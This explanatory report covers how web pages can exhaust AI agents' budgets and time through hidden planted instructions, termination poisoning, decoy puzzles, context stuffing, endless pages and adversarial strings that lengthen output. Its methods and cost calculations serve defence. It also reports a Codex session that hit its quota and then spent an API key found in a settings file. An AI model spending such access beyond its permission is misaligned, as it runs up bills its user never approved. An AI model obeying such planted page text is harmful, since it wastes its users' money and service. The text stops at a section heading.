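# Denial of service against AI agents through web content: long outputs, wasteful loops and the limits that contain them

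## What is a denial-of-service attack on an AI agent, and how can a web page carry one?

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer system slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. An AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop to carry out a task in many small steps, is vulnerable to a version of this attack through the web pages it reads.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three dishwashers. Normally the agent would run a search, open six or seven pages and write a short table. But one of the pages, on a review site, contains a claim in white type on a white background that no comparison is complete until every model in the site's catalogue has been compared with every other. The agent treats this as part of its task, opens forty more pages and works through several hundred pairings. It either delivers the table twenty minutes late or reaches a limit and delivers nothing. Nobody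 has stolen anything, and the table may be correct if it arrives, but the user has lost time and somebody has a larger bill.

### The loop

The extra work comes from the loop in which an agent runs. The model at the centre only takes in text and produces more text, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions such as opening a web page. At each turn, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that moment: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The model then writes its choice of action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. One model call and the resulting action make up a step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of an action, or when the harness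 enforces a limit. The limit may be an output cap on how much the model writes in one call, a step budget on how many steps a task may take, or a spend cap on money or total usage.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Many models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. Users usually pay for these tokens, even though they often never see them.

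The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent normally sends it the text from the review site again at every later step, along with the rest of the context. The model also determines from this context whether the task is done. A web page can therefore influence when an agent's loop ends, whereas a conventional program sets that condition in code that outsiders can't edit.

Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software-security firm, that one request can become "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes" as the agent reasons at length, calls outside services and repeatedly retries a failed step. Cohen pointed out that an agent can get stuck in a loop and use up its budget even without an attacker. An attacker therefore only has to encourage a failure that the agent's design already allows.

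### Why a page can give orders

The white paragraph on the review site is an example of indirect prompt injection: text that someone plants in content an agent will read, written so that the model acts on it as if it were an instruction. ("Indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model. The agent fetches the text itself.)

The attack works because the user's request and the page reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Databases once had a similar weakness: a customer could type part of a database command into the surname field, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with the parameterized query, which sends the command and the data separately so that a surname can never run as a command. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, and that every mitigation therefore "lowers probability without reaching zero".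 A harness can put markers around page text and tell the model to distrust the text inside them, and developers can train models to respect the markers. But the model processes the markers as tokens too, so they can't reliably block instructions in the page.

Better markers would still leave a problem, because an agent is supposed to let pages change what it does. If a page reports that one of the dishwashers is under recall, a good agent reads the recall notice. "Check the recall list before you buy" is an instruction that is also sound advice, and a filter that removed every sentence like it would remove much of what makes the web useful. The hostile paragraph differs from the helpful one mainly in whether the extra work is worth doing, which is hard to judge from the text alone.

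The user is unlikely to notice any of this, because a person looking at the page sees an ordinary review. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), lists several ways to hide planted instructions, including very small text, text in the colour of the background, and hidden elements in a page's code.

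Some of these attacks need no instruction. A page can make an agent do useless work by being enormous, or by containing a puzzle that the model starts to solve. A defence that looks only for planted commands would miss both.

### Service, wallet and some neighbouring problems

When the service keeps running but its owner's bill climbs, the usual name is denial of wallet. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a list of risks that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project publishes, ties the idea to cloud AI services that charge per use. The line between the two attacks is thin. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* describes how pressure on a victim's costs can also set off automatic purchases of extra computing capacity, fill up internal queues and end in slow or refused service for everyone else. Often the same wasted work produces a bill or an outage depending on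 which gives way first, the money or the machines. (Who ends up paying depends on the contract.)

Indirect prompt injection is better known as a way to steal data or trigger harmful actions, so much of the current advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to restrict what a fooled model can reach. This is good advice, but it helps less against denial of service. An agent that has only a search tool and a page reader, with no passwords, e-mail account or power to buy anything, has little to leak and can break very little, but an attacker can still make it read forty needless pages.

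MITRE also separates cost harvesting from resource hijacking, where attackers use a victim's computers for their own purposes. In the dishwasher case, the agent's work is of no use to anyone, so if the harm is deliberate, it is the attacker's only aim. The motive might be commercial rivalry or a site owner's irritation with automated visitors. Agents and crawlers can cause such irritation by overloading the websites they visit, but this report is about the reverse problem, in which a site's content harms the agent's user or operator.

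### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker who works through a web page is in a weak position in most respects. They control some text on the web, which may be a whole site or only a product review or forum comment on someone else's. They do not know the user's request, the developer's instructions, or how many steps the harness allows. They can choose a topic that draws certain visitors, but they cannot otherwise pick a victim. They also get little feedback, although an attacker who runs the whole site can count an agent's requests in the server log.

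Attackers pay almost nothing. They write the text once, then pay only to serve the page on each visit. They need no account with an AI company, so no company's quota applies to them. Security engineers call this imbalance asymmetric. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses describes products that let an adversary cause excessive resource use "without requiring the adversary to invest equivalent work".

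The usual measure of an attack's effect on the victim is the amplification factor, which is the resources a task uses under attack divided by the resources it uses without the attack. If the dishwasher comparison takes 50,000 tokens on clean pages and 600,000 when one of the pages is hostile, the factor is 12. The factor means little without the baseline. A page that adds the same 550,000 tokens to a research task that already needed a million has a factor of only 1.55.

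Not knowing the agent's settings also hinders an attacker less than one might expect. Many products run on the same commercially available models and so share their weaknesses, as MITRE notes in ATLAS. Before publishing anything, an attacker can test against a provider's public interface or an offline copy of the model, though not against the target agent's own harness and limits. Laboratory studies sometimes give the attacker more than this, such as the exact question or the model's internal weights, and a factor measured under those conditions may overstate what a stranger's web page can do.

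### Older attacks of the same kind

Attacks that use a small input to cause a large amount of work long predate language models. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach attacked hash tables, which programs commonly use to store items and find them quickly. A hash table puts each item in one of many buckets, and it is fast because a bucket normally holds only one or two items. If an attacker chooses items that all land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new item with every item already there, so adding *n* items takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. For ten thousand items, that is fifty million comparisons, while a well-spread table needs on the order of ten thousand. Using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, Crosby and Wallach made a network-monitoring program called Bro drop as much as 71% of its traffic.

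In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They searched for inputs that would make a model use as much energy or time as possible, and reported that these inputs used 10 to 200 times as much energy as ordinary ones on the vision and language models they tested. One version of the search needed access to the model's internals, while the other needed only measurements of time or energy. The models were small by present standards, and the attacker fed them the inputs directly.

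*Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, introduced attacks delivered through retrieved content and named them indirect prompt injection. The harms it described included loss of availability as well as data theft and manipulation. Planted text could make a model perform time-consuming background tasks before it answered, which often caused the request to time out, or could stop it from answering at all. The paper demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how much extra work the text caused.

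Crosby and Wallach could fix the problem for hash tables by choosing the hash function at random, so that an attacker can no longer predict which items will collide. There is no equally neat fix for agents. A hash table should never need fifty million comparisons for ten thousand items, so a designer can rule that case out, but a designer can't rule out long reading in the same way because an agent sometimes has a good reason to read forty more pages.

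### Where the risk lists put it

The two best-known public catalogues of AI security risks both include this attack, but they classify it differently. OWASP treats it as a weakness in the victim's system. The tenth entry in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models is "Unbounded Consumption", which OWASP defines as a failure to stop users from running "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is a run of the model). This category covers floods of requests, oversized inputs, denial of wallet, and copying a model by asking it huge numbers of questions.

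In all six of the entry's example scenarios, the attacker deals with the application directly, as a customer or an intruder would. A web page set up to attack visiting agents falls under the entry's heading but matches none of these scenarios. One of the recommended remedies, a quota on requests from any single source, would count the extra work caused by such a page against the innocent user.

Unbounded Consumption rose to sixth in the August 2026 list. That edition was the first to use incident data as well as opinion, which OWASP (2026) describes as a test of community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents. According to ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to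 sort. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of each ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders kept the data's share low so that one year of noisy data could not overturn the practitioners' judgement.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, attributes the climb from tenth to sixth to the practitioners' vote, as exhausted budgets became visible on invoices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports a similar reason from OWASP itself, the resources and costs involved. The higher ranking is not evidence that such attacks have become common.

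According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's interpretation, the entry's emphasis has also shifted to cost asymmetry, where attackers use crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows to trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". This is closer to an attack by a hostile web page. But stolen credentials alone could account for many alarming bills, and the entry's rank doesn't distinguish those from bills caused by web pages.

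MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists three methods under Cost Harvesting: sending many cheap queries, sending a few very expensive ones, and Agentic Resource Consumption, which MITRE added on 30 March 2026. The third is the closest match in either catalogue to the dishwasher case. The attacker uses prompt injection, or tampers with the data a tool returns, to make an agent run needless lookups, searches that trigger many more searches, or loops in which the agent keeps delegating new tasks to itself. MITRE labels the technique's maturity "Feasible". It labels the older and broader Denial of AI Service, which includes plain floods of requests, "Demonstrated", and jailbreaking, the practice of talking a model out of its safety rules, "Realized".

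### Five routes

Page text can interfere with the agent's loop at several points. It can give the model too much to read, by being huge or by leading to many other pages, and the model may have to reread that material at each later step. It can also make the model write too much, for example by calling for an exhaustive list. A decoy problem, which is an irrelevant but laborious puzzle placed in the page, can use up reasoning tokens while the visible answer stays short and correct. MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* lists long inputs, very long outputs and complex reasoning as ways to raise the cost of a single query. It adds that a few such queries may be harder to detect and block than a flood of queries.

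Only a system that runs in a loop, as an agent does, can take too many steps. In termination poisoning, text on the page makes the agent judge its task unfinished, so it keeps working. Each step may look reasonable, and none has to be long.

The remaining route is to make the agent stop too early. A page may lead the agent to conclude that the material is unavailable or the task is forbidden, so it gives up without producing the dishwasher comparison the user asked for. This wastes few tokens, and the amplification factor can even fall below one, so an operator who watches only for high spending will not notice the failure.

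## How does wasted work become a bill or a delay, and who bears it?

Providers usually charge more for each token a model writes than for each one it reads, so the cost of one agent run is:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + tool fees

Reasoning tokens usually count as output, which costs more than input because the model has to generate it one token at a time (Bai, Huang and colleagues, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026). Tool fees depend on the agent. A search service may charge for each query, and an agent that can start cloud machines also adds the cost of renting them.

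A hostile page can raise any of these terms. In a long agent run, input usually costs more in total than output because the model keeps rereading it, even though output has a higher price per token.

### Why a long run costs more than its length suggests

Suppose the context starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, made up of the model's own writing and whatever the tool returned. The first step reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *a*, the third *c* + 2*a*, and so on. Over *T* steps the model reads

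*Tc* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens.

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows roughly with its square. If an agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, about the size of a short web page with the model's comment on it, it reads 580,000 tokens over 20 steps and 10.9 million over 100. Five times as many steps therefore require nearly nineteen times as much reading. The steps an attacker adds at the end of a run are also the most expensive, since step 100 reads 208,000 tokens and step 1 reads 10,000.

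Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the processed form of text the model has already read and charges much less to reuse it. Nearly all of an agent's context repeats the previous step's, so only the newest part is charged at full price. The table shows the effect at illustrative round prices of $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million of cached input and $15 per million of output, with the model writing 500 tokens per step.

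| | 20 steps | 100 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 580,000 | 10,900,000 | 18.8 times |
| Of these, new to the model | 48,000 | 208,000 | 4.3 times |
| Input cost without caching | $1.74 | $32.70 | 18.8 times |
| Input cost with caching | $0.30 | $3.83 | 12.6 times |
| Output cost | $0.15 | $0.75 | 5 times |
| Total with caching | $0.45 | $4.58 | 10.1 times |

Caching cuts the input bill for the hundred-step run by 88%, but the bill still grows faster than the number of steps, because the cost of rereading cached input grows with the square of that number. By step 100, rereading makes up more than four-fifths of the input cost. In real runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues likewise found that cached input was the largest part of the dollar cost in every phase of the work, even though a single output token cost dozens of times as much as a cached one.

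The discount lasts only until the cached text expires, in some cases after five minutes, so a web server that kept an agent waiting longer than that could make the provider charge for the whole context again. At step 100 in the example, that would cost 62 cents instead of 7, though only if the harness was willing to wait that long for a page. Many harnesses summarise old material when the context gets long, which stops the growth, but the summary is new text, so it costs full price the first time. Some models also cost more once the context passes a certain length. The developer Daniel Vaughan (2026), in *The 272K Tripwire*, warns that crossing 272,000 tokens of context with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 can double the bill.

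### How much costs vary without an attacker

Bai and colleagues ran a coding agent with eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. There was no attack, so the results give an idea of how much ordinary agent costs vary. When the same model repeated the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the extreme case one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Token use also depended on the model, with Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a web-research agent may behave differently from a coding agent.

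Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. Termination poisoning would exploit the same weakness.

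All this makes an attack hard to spot from the bill, because operators can't easily estimate what a task should have cost. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to forecast their own token use, the forecasts were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Human judgement was not much better. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), another study of coding agents, reports more encouraging results: a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new task, and for some tasks a more careful description cuts the cost substantially.

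Companies are also used to overspending on AI, so they could mistake a modest attack for an ordinary overrun. In a survey by the security company WitnessAI, which Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year.

### How to read an amplification factor

The amplification factor depends on what one counts. If a hostile page stretches the run in the table from 20 steps to 100, the factor is 5 in steps, about 19 in tokens read and about 10 in money with caching. A comparison between two studies is therefore fair only if both use the same measure.

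Averaging factors over tasks with very different baselines can also mislead. Suppose an attack adds about 50,000 tokens to each of two tasks. One is a quick question that normally takes 1,000 tokens, so its factor is about 50. The other is a research job that normally takes a million, so its factor is 1.05. The average factor is about 25, but the combined bill rises by only 10%.

This matters when a study tests a model on single questions and a reader applies the result to agents. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code. At that ratio, if an attack made a chat a hundred times longer, the same number of extra tokens would lengthen the agent's task by only about a twelfth. The gap varies widely with the kind of work. The research firm Gartner, which Lichtenberg also cites, estimates that agents need only 5 to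 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot exchange.

The success rate matters too. If researchers calculate the factor *A* only from the attacks that worked, and the attack works with probability *p*, then the expected factor per visit is

*pA* + (1 − *p*).

Suppose the page about dishwashers multiplies an agent's token use by 12 when it works, but works on only one visit in four. The expected factor is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 = 3.75. (The formula assumes that a failed attack costs nothing. In practice the model still reads the planted text and may spend some reasoning tokens on deciding to ignore it.)

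The effect on an operator's total bill also depends on how many tasks encounter such a page. If one task in a thousand does, and the tasks are otherwise alike, an expected factor of 3.75 raises the bill by less than 0.3%. To hurt a large operator, an attacker therefore needs either a page that many agents visit or a very large factor. A single user runs far fewer tasks, so one affected task can make up a much larger share of their bill.

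Finally, identical runs commonly differ twofold, so a measured factor of 2 could be chance unless the researchers repeated both the clean and the attacked run several times.

### How wasted work becomes delay

A model writes one token at a time, so longer outputs take longer. At 80 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 12.5 seconds. If a decoy problem first makes the model write 30,000 reasoning tokens, the user waits more than six minutes longer for the same answer. A hundred extra steps of ten seconds each add almost seventeen minutes.

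The delay can spread to people who never visited the page. While a model processes a request, the server keeps intermediate results for every token of the context in GPU memory. Suppose these results take up 300 kilobytes per token and the server has 90 gigabytes free. It can process thirty requests of 10,000 tokens at once, but only three requests of 100,000 tokens. Any other requests have to wait.

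Queueing theory gives an idea of how bad the wait can get. For a single server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random, the average wait before service is

*W* = *λ*E[*S*²] / 2(1 − *ρ*),

where *λ* is the number of arrivals per second, E[*S*²] is the average of the squared service times, and *ρ* is the fraction of the time that the server is busy. Say a request arrives every 20 seconds on average and takes 10 seconds. The server is busy half the time and the average wait is 5 seconds. Now let one request in fifty take 300 seconds instead. The server is busy 79% of the time, and the average wait rises to 226 seconds, or nearly four minutes. A few very long requests do so much damage because the service time enters the formula as a square, and because the server has less idle time in which to catch up.

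Real services are sturdier than this example because they process many requests at once on many machines and can move work from a busy machine to an idle one. OpenAI says better load balancing alone has dramatically reduced the cost of serving its models. The example better fits a company that runs its own model on one or two servers, where a few stuck agents could delay everyone else in the office. A company that rents its model can have a similar problem if the provider limits how many tokens its account may use per minute, because all the company's customers then share that allowance.

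### Who pays

Under metered access, the provider charges the account whose key (a secret code that identifies the customer) came with the request. The customer pays regardless of why the model did the work, and even if the task fails. Someone who runs an agent with their own key therefore pays for the work a hostile page causes. If an online shop runs the agent for its visitors, the shop pays and the visitor loses only time.

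The account holder is also billed when someone else uses their key. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that a stranger used a forgotten key belonging to Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant, to send more than 60,000 requests overnight, and that Davies got the bill. This was theft of access, not an attack through a web page, but it leaves the account holder in much the same position, with a bill for work they never wanted.

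Automatic payment can keep owners from noticing what an agent is spending. Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, told Lichtenberg that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost $1,000. The account charged a bank card whenever its balance ran out, and Jenkins found out only when he glanced at a usage dashboard over dinner. Part of the money had paid for the agent's own mistakes, for which Jenkins said there was "no refund button."

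Company accounts can also be slow to show costs. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that Amazon's cloud logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. A team that watches only its spending may learn of a runaway agent after it has finished.

With a flat subscription, the user pays the same every month, and the provider bears the cost of the extra computing up to the plan's limit. But the wasted work uses up part of the user's quota, and once the quota is gone, the user must wait for it to reset or buy more. An attack meant to run up costs therefore becomes a denial of service for the subscriber.

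OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "Ultra" mode in which several sub-agents work on one task. Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, estimates that five to ten Ultra tasks can use up a five-hour allowance that would otherwise cover 75 to 400 standard tasks. Other OpenAI products draw on the same allowance, so an agent that wastes it on a web page could leave its user without a coding assistant until the allowance resets.

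Codex users have described such losses on OpenAI's forum, though without any sign of an attack. In *Why is token usage in Codex increasing so quickly now?*, one user reports that a single 56-minute task consumed an entire five-hour limit. In *Sudden extreme reduction in remaining usage even with Pro 5x*, another saw their remaining weekly allowance fall from about 43% to 26% while a task ran for around half an hour. Neither knew the cause. The second suspected a loop, but a change in how Codex counts usage would look the same to a user.

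A quota doesn't always contain the loss, either. A developer with the forum name dev112 describes in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) how ten Codex sessions were working through a large batch of images and videos under instructions to continue until the batch was complete. One of them ran out of subscription quota. It then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's metered service directly, using a key that lay in a settings file in the same folder. In one day these scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of roughly $453. A Google key in the same file ran up further charges, which the developer could not separate from normal use. The month's OpenAI bill came to $812.47, although the developer had set a limit of $600, and OpenAI's support closed the case without compensation. (What spending limits actually stop is the subject of a later section.)

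Nobody had told the agent whether it could spend money, and the developer had pressed it in the instructions to finish. A hostile page that applied the same pressure might get the same result, but only from an agent that can run its own code and read a key, which an agent with just a browser cannot do.

On a free tier, the provider pays the whole bill and the user loses the day's allowance. If this happened often, the provider could tighten limits for all its free users, including those who were never attacked. Flat prices are similarly vulnerable. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions worked for chatbots because a typical user consumed a predictable and bounded number of tokens, and that agents break this assumption.

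### Runaway agents without an attacker

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, contains the most expensive accident of this kind that has been described in some detail. Churchill (2026) recounts it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company had set an agent to reconcile irregularities in its ledger, with permission to read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions, causing an outage.

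No web page was involved, and the figures suggest that an ordinary browsing agent would have trouble doing the same. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four per second, and each cost over $3. An agent that waits for a language model to answer before each step can hardly work that fast, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel or went to other services. By comparison, the agent from the table, running for an hour at one step every ten seconds, would complete 360 steps and read about 133 million tokens, if the harness let its context grow that far. At the table's prices, this would cost about $45 with caching and $400 without.

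An attacker who wanted to cause a $50,000 bill would therefore need an expensive model, an agent that can start many sub-agents or call costly tools, or a large number of victims. Costs do rise quickly when agents run in parallel. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI and the creator of the agent software OpenClaw, deliberately ran about a hundred copies of Codex at once on a software project. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that the copies used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, which comes to about 79,000 per request. OpenAI paid the $1.3 million bill.

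Other runaway tasks don't produce a large bill but still leave the user without results. In *GPT-5.6*, a forum post about 25,000 calls that produced no results, a Codex user describes losing a whole usage window on 29 July 2026 to what looked like a fault in the program. After reading the logs, the user concluded that the software had probably become stuck in a cycle of restarting and summarising its own context. Larger jobs earlier that month had finished without trouble.

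## How can a page overfill an agent's input or draw out its output?

The simplest way for a page to waste an agent's resources is to be very large. How much harm this does depends on how the harness handles the page. Typically it downloads the page, converts it to plain text, shortens the text if it is too long, and inserts the result into the context. Some agents also render the page as a browser would before converting it.

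Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a service that reads web pages for the company's Claude models, puts an average web page of 10 kilobytes at about 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page at about 25,000, and a research paper in PDF format at about 125,000. The tool doesn't run a page's scripts (the small programs embedded in it), so it receives only the text that the server sends. An agent that controls a real browser does run them, and a script can keep adding text after the page has loaded, so the page has no fixed size.

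### Crashes before the model reads anything

A large page can do harm during the download. OSV's *GHSA-p536-vvpp-9mc8* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a problem in OpenClaw's page reader through which an enormous page, or one with extremely deeply nested HTML elements, could exhaust the gateway process's memory and crash it. The developers fixed this in February 2026 by limiting the download size before the software interprets the page.

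To protect memory, a size limit must be applied before the whole file is loaded. OpenClaw had a limit for media files, but according to OSV's *GHSA-j27p-hq53-9wgc* (2026), it loaded the whole file into memory before checking the limit. The flaw in mcp-searxng, a tool that lets agents read web pages, was different. GitLab's *GHSA-xcqx-9jf5-w339* (2026) reports that the tool asked the server for the page's length in advance and refused anything over 5 megabytes. But servers don't have to state a length, and when one didn't, the tool read everything it sent. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53803* adds that converting such a page to text also ties up the processor, and that an attacker can reach the flaw through prompt injection.

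A time limit on downloads is a poor substitute for a size limit. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, tested 20 popular open-source agents and reports 36 flaws in 16 of them that could let an attacker exhaust memory or disk space. One agent set a 30-second timeout on downloads, which the paper estimates still allows about 300 megabytes per file, and never deleted the files. The actual limit may be higher, because the printed code uses Python's Requests library, where the timeout limits how long a server may stay silent, not how long the whole download may take. A server that sends a few bytes every 20 seconds could therefore hold the connection open indefinitely, as some tarpits do. In these tests the attacker typed requests directly to the agent, so a web page would first have to get the agent to download the file.

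These crashes can happen without a long model call. An operator would see a dead process or a full disk, but the token bill might not change. The crashes are fairly easy to prevent, since the harness can count bytes as they arrive and stop reading at a fixed limit.

### What the harness cuts

Most harnesses also limit how much of a page reaches the model, but the limits vary widely. In *Agent platform comparisons* (2026), Rhyannon Rodriguez tested how eight products and tools read pages. The reference page reader for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, returns 5,000 characters at a time by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a smaller model to extract the relevant parts of any page over about 100,000 characters. Rodriguez found no fixed limit for GitHub Copilot, although one of its reading methods returned only excerpts. Agents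 sometimes said they had read a complete page when they hadn't.

Truncating a page limits how many tokens it uses, but may remove the part the user needs. Agent Ecosystem Testing, the project behind Rodriguez's comparison, found that the text before the first heading made up 81% of one short documentation page and 97.5% of a long one. Most of that text was menus and links. In *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the same project reports that a limit of 5,000 tokens cut a page off before its tutorial began.

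An attacker could imitate this by putting filler at the top of a page, but on their own site they would mostly be hiding their own content. The tactic makes more sense on a page with several authors. For example, a very long first review of a dishwasher could push all the other customers' reviews past the point where the text is cut off.

Filler on a page can also push earlier instructions out of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) calls this "context stuffing". In its experiments, the attack became effective once the page filled 60–70% of the window. An agent that loses the user's request this way may do the wrong task or none.

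Sixty percent of a 200,000-token window is 120,000 tokens, or about 480 kilobytes of text at Anthropic's ratio of four bytes per token. A limit of 100,000 characters per page would prevent a single page from adding that much text, but five pages in a row could still do it. The attack also depends on the harness dropping the oldest text first. If the harness always keeps the user's request and the developer's instructions, a long page can only displace other material, such as earlier search results.

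### Paying for the same page again

A page that stays in the context also costs money each time the model rereads it. Suppose a page of 25,000 tokens arrives at the end of step 5 in a 20-step run. The model then reads it in each of the remaining 15 steps, for a total of 375,000 tokens. At the illustrative prices in the previous section, this costs about $1.13 without caching and 18 cents with it. The clean 20-step run in that section cost 45 cents with caching, so the page raises the bill to 1.4 times that amount. A 125,000-token PDF arriving at the same step would add 90 cents with caching, which would triple the bill for the clean run.

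In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), Chen, Lyu and colleagues distinguish attacks that return a single huge result from those that make smaller additions, which stay in the context and cost money repeatedly. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested the smaller kind in *Persistent Billable State* (2026). They had an agent running on GPT-5.5 retrieve three pages of a document for a task, and added 400 tokens of padding to the first page. The model's input was 404, 407 and 404 tokens longer than normal in the next three calls, even though the later pages were clean, because the padding stayed in the context. With padding on every page, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. When the harness removed the padding before the next call, the excess almost disappeared and the agent still finished the task. The test was small, with eight sessions and usable token counts for only six.

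The same paper reports that, across 243 sessions with older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, total input was up to 14,293 times the input of the session's first call. This ratio is not an amplification factor as defined earlier, because a clean run also reads far more in total than in its first call. By this measure, the clean 20-step run in the previous section would score 58. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and clean runs over the same four turns, their simplest attack raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with another. That comparison leaves out any extra steps the attack might cause, so it probably understates the effect on an agent that can keep running.

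### Pages without an end

Limits on the size of a page don't help much if the site has an unlimited number of pages. A server can generate each page on request and end it with a link to the next, and Google found an endless page like this on the real web. Anthropic's tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but these include links on pages it has fetched. The tool has no default limit on the number of fetches, although developers can set one.

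A single very long page can have a similar effect if the tool delivers it in pieces. At 5,000 characters per call, a page of a million characters takes 200 calls. If all the pieces stay in the context, the model rereads the earlier ones at each call and processes about 25 million tokens in total to read a 250,000-token page.

In practice, agents seem to stop reading well before that. Windsurf Cascade, another coding agent, also reads long pages in pieces. Rodriguez found that it often read all of a page with up to about 14 pieces, read less consistently at around 35, and sampled only a few pieces when there were more than 50. An endless page therefore probably needs something else to keep the agent reading, such as a claim that the answer is on the next page.

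Summarising old material reduces the number of tokens each call uses but doesn't end the run. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to compress an agent's context, points out that a compression threshold limits the size of any single input but not the total over a run. An agent on an endless site would keep using tokens to read new pages.

### How a model stops writing

Long output is harder to cause through a web page, because the model's own predictions normally determine where its reply ends. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and generation stops when the software picks it. If the software never picks it, the model keeps writing until it reaches the output cap or runs out of context.

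If the end token had the same probability *q* at every position, replies would average 1/*q* tokens, so a probability of 1% would give an average of 100 tokens and 0.01% would give 10,000. In real text, the probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and jumps where the answer could reasonably end. An attacker can try to reduce those jumps with specially chosen text, or can set a task with no natural end, such as counting upwards.

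Researchers have tried both, but most of them had more access to the model than someone who writes a web page.

### With the model's weights

An attacker who has a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used this access to find a jumbled string of 64 tokens that made Meta's LLaMA-2 chat model start its reply by repeating a greeting. The model's normal replies averaged 128 tokens, and the longest in 50 trials had 178. With the string, replies averaged 6,019 tokens. The model soon switched from the greeting to gibberish and kept writing. Geiping and colleagues noted that the software should have had a stricter output cap.

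In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for 32-token strings that made the end token unlikely at every position. They tested the strings on 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and replies became roughly 2 to 13 times as long. The largest increases came from models that normally wrote little. For example, a model called Samantha went from an average of 314 tokens to 3,952, with a limit of 4,096. LLaMA-7B already averaged 611 tokens in a test with a limit of 1,024, so its average length could not double.

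The strings were also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Dong and colleagues tested most chat models at a low temperature. When they raised it from 0.1 to 0.7 for StableLM, the share of replies that reached the limit fell from 98% to 33%.

An attacker could prepare such a string on an open model and put it on a web page, but neither paper tested whether it would still work there. Dong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the exact template around the input, whereas text on a web page reaches the model among thousands of other tokens that the attacker can't predict. If the string did work, the harness might not find a valid action in the gibberish and would have to retry or stop.

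### With control over training data

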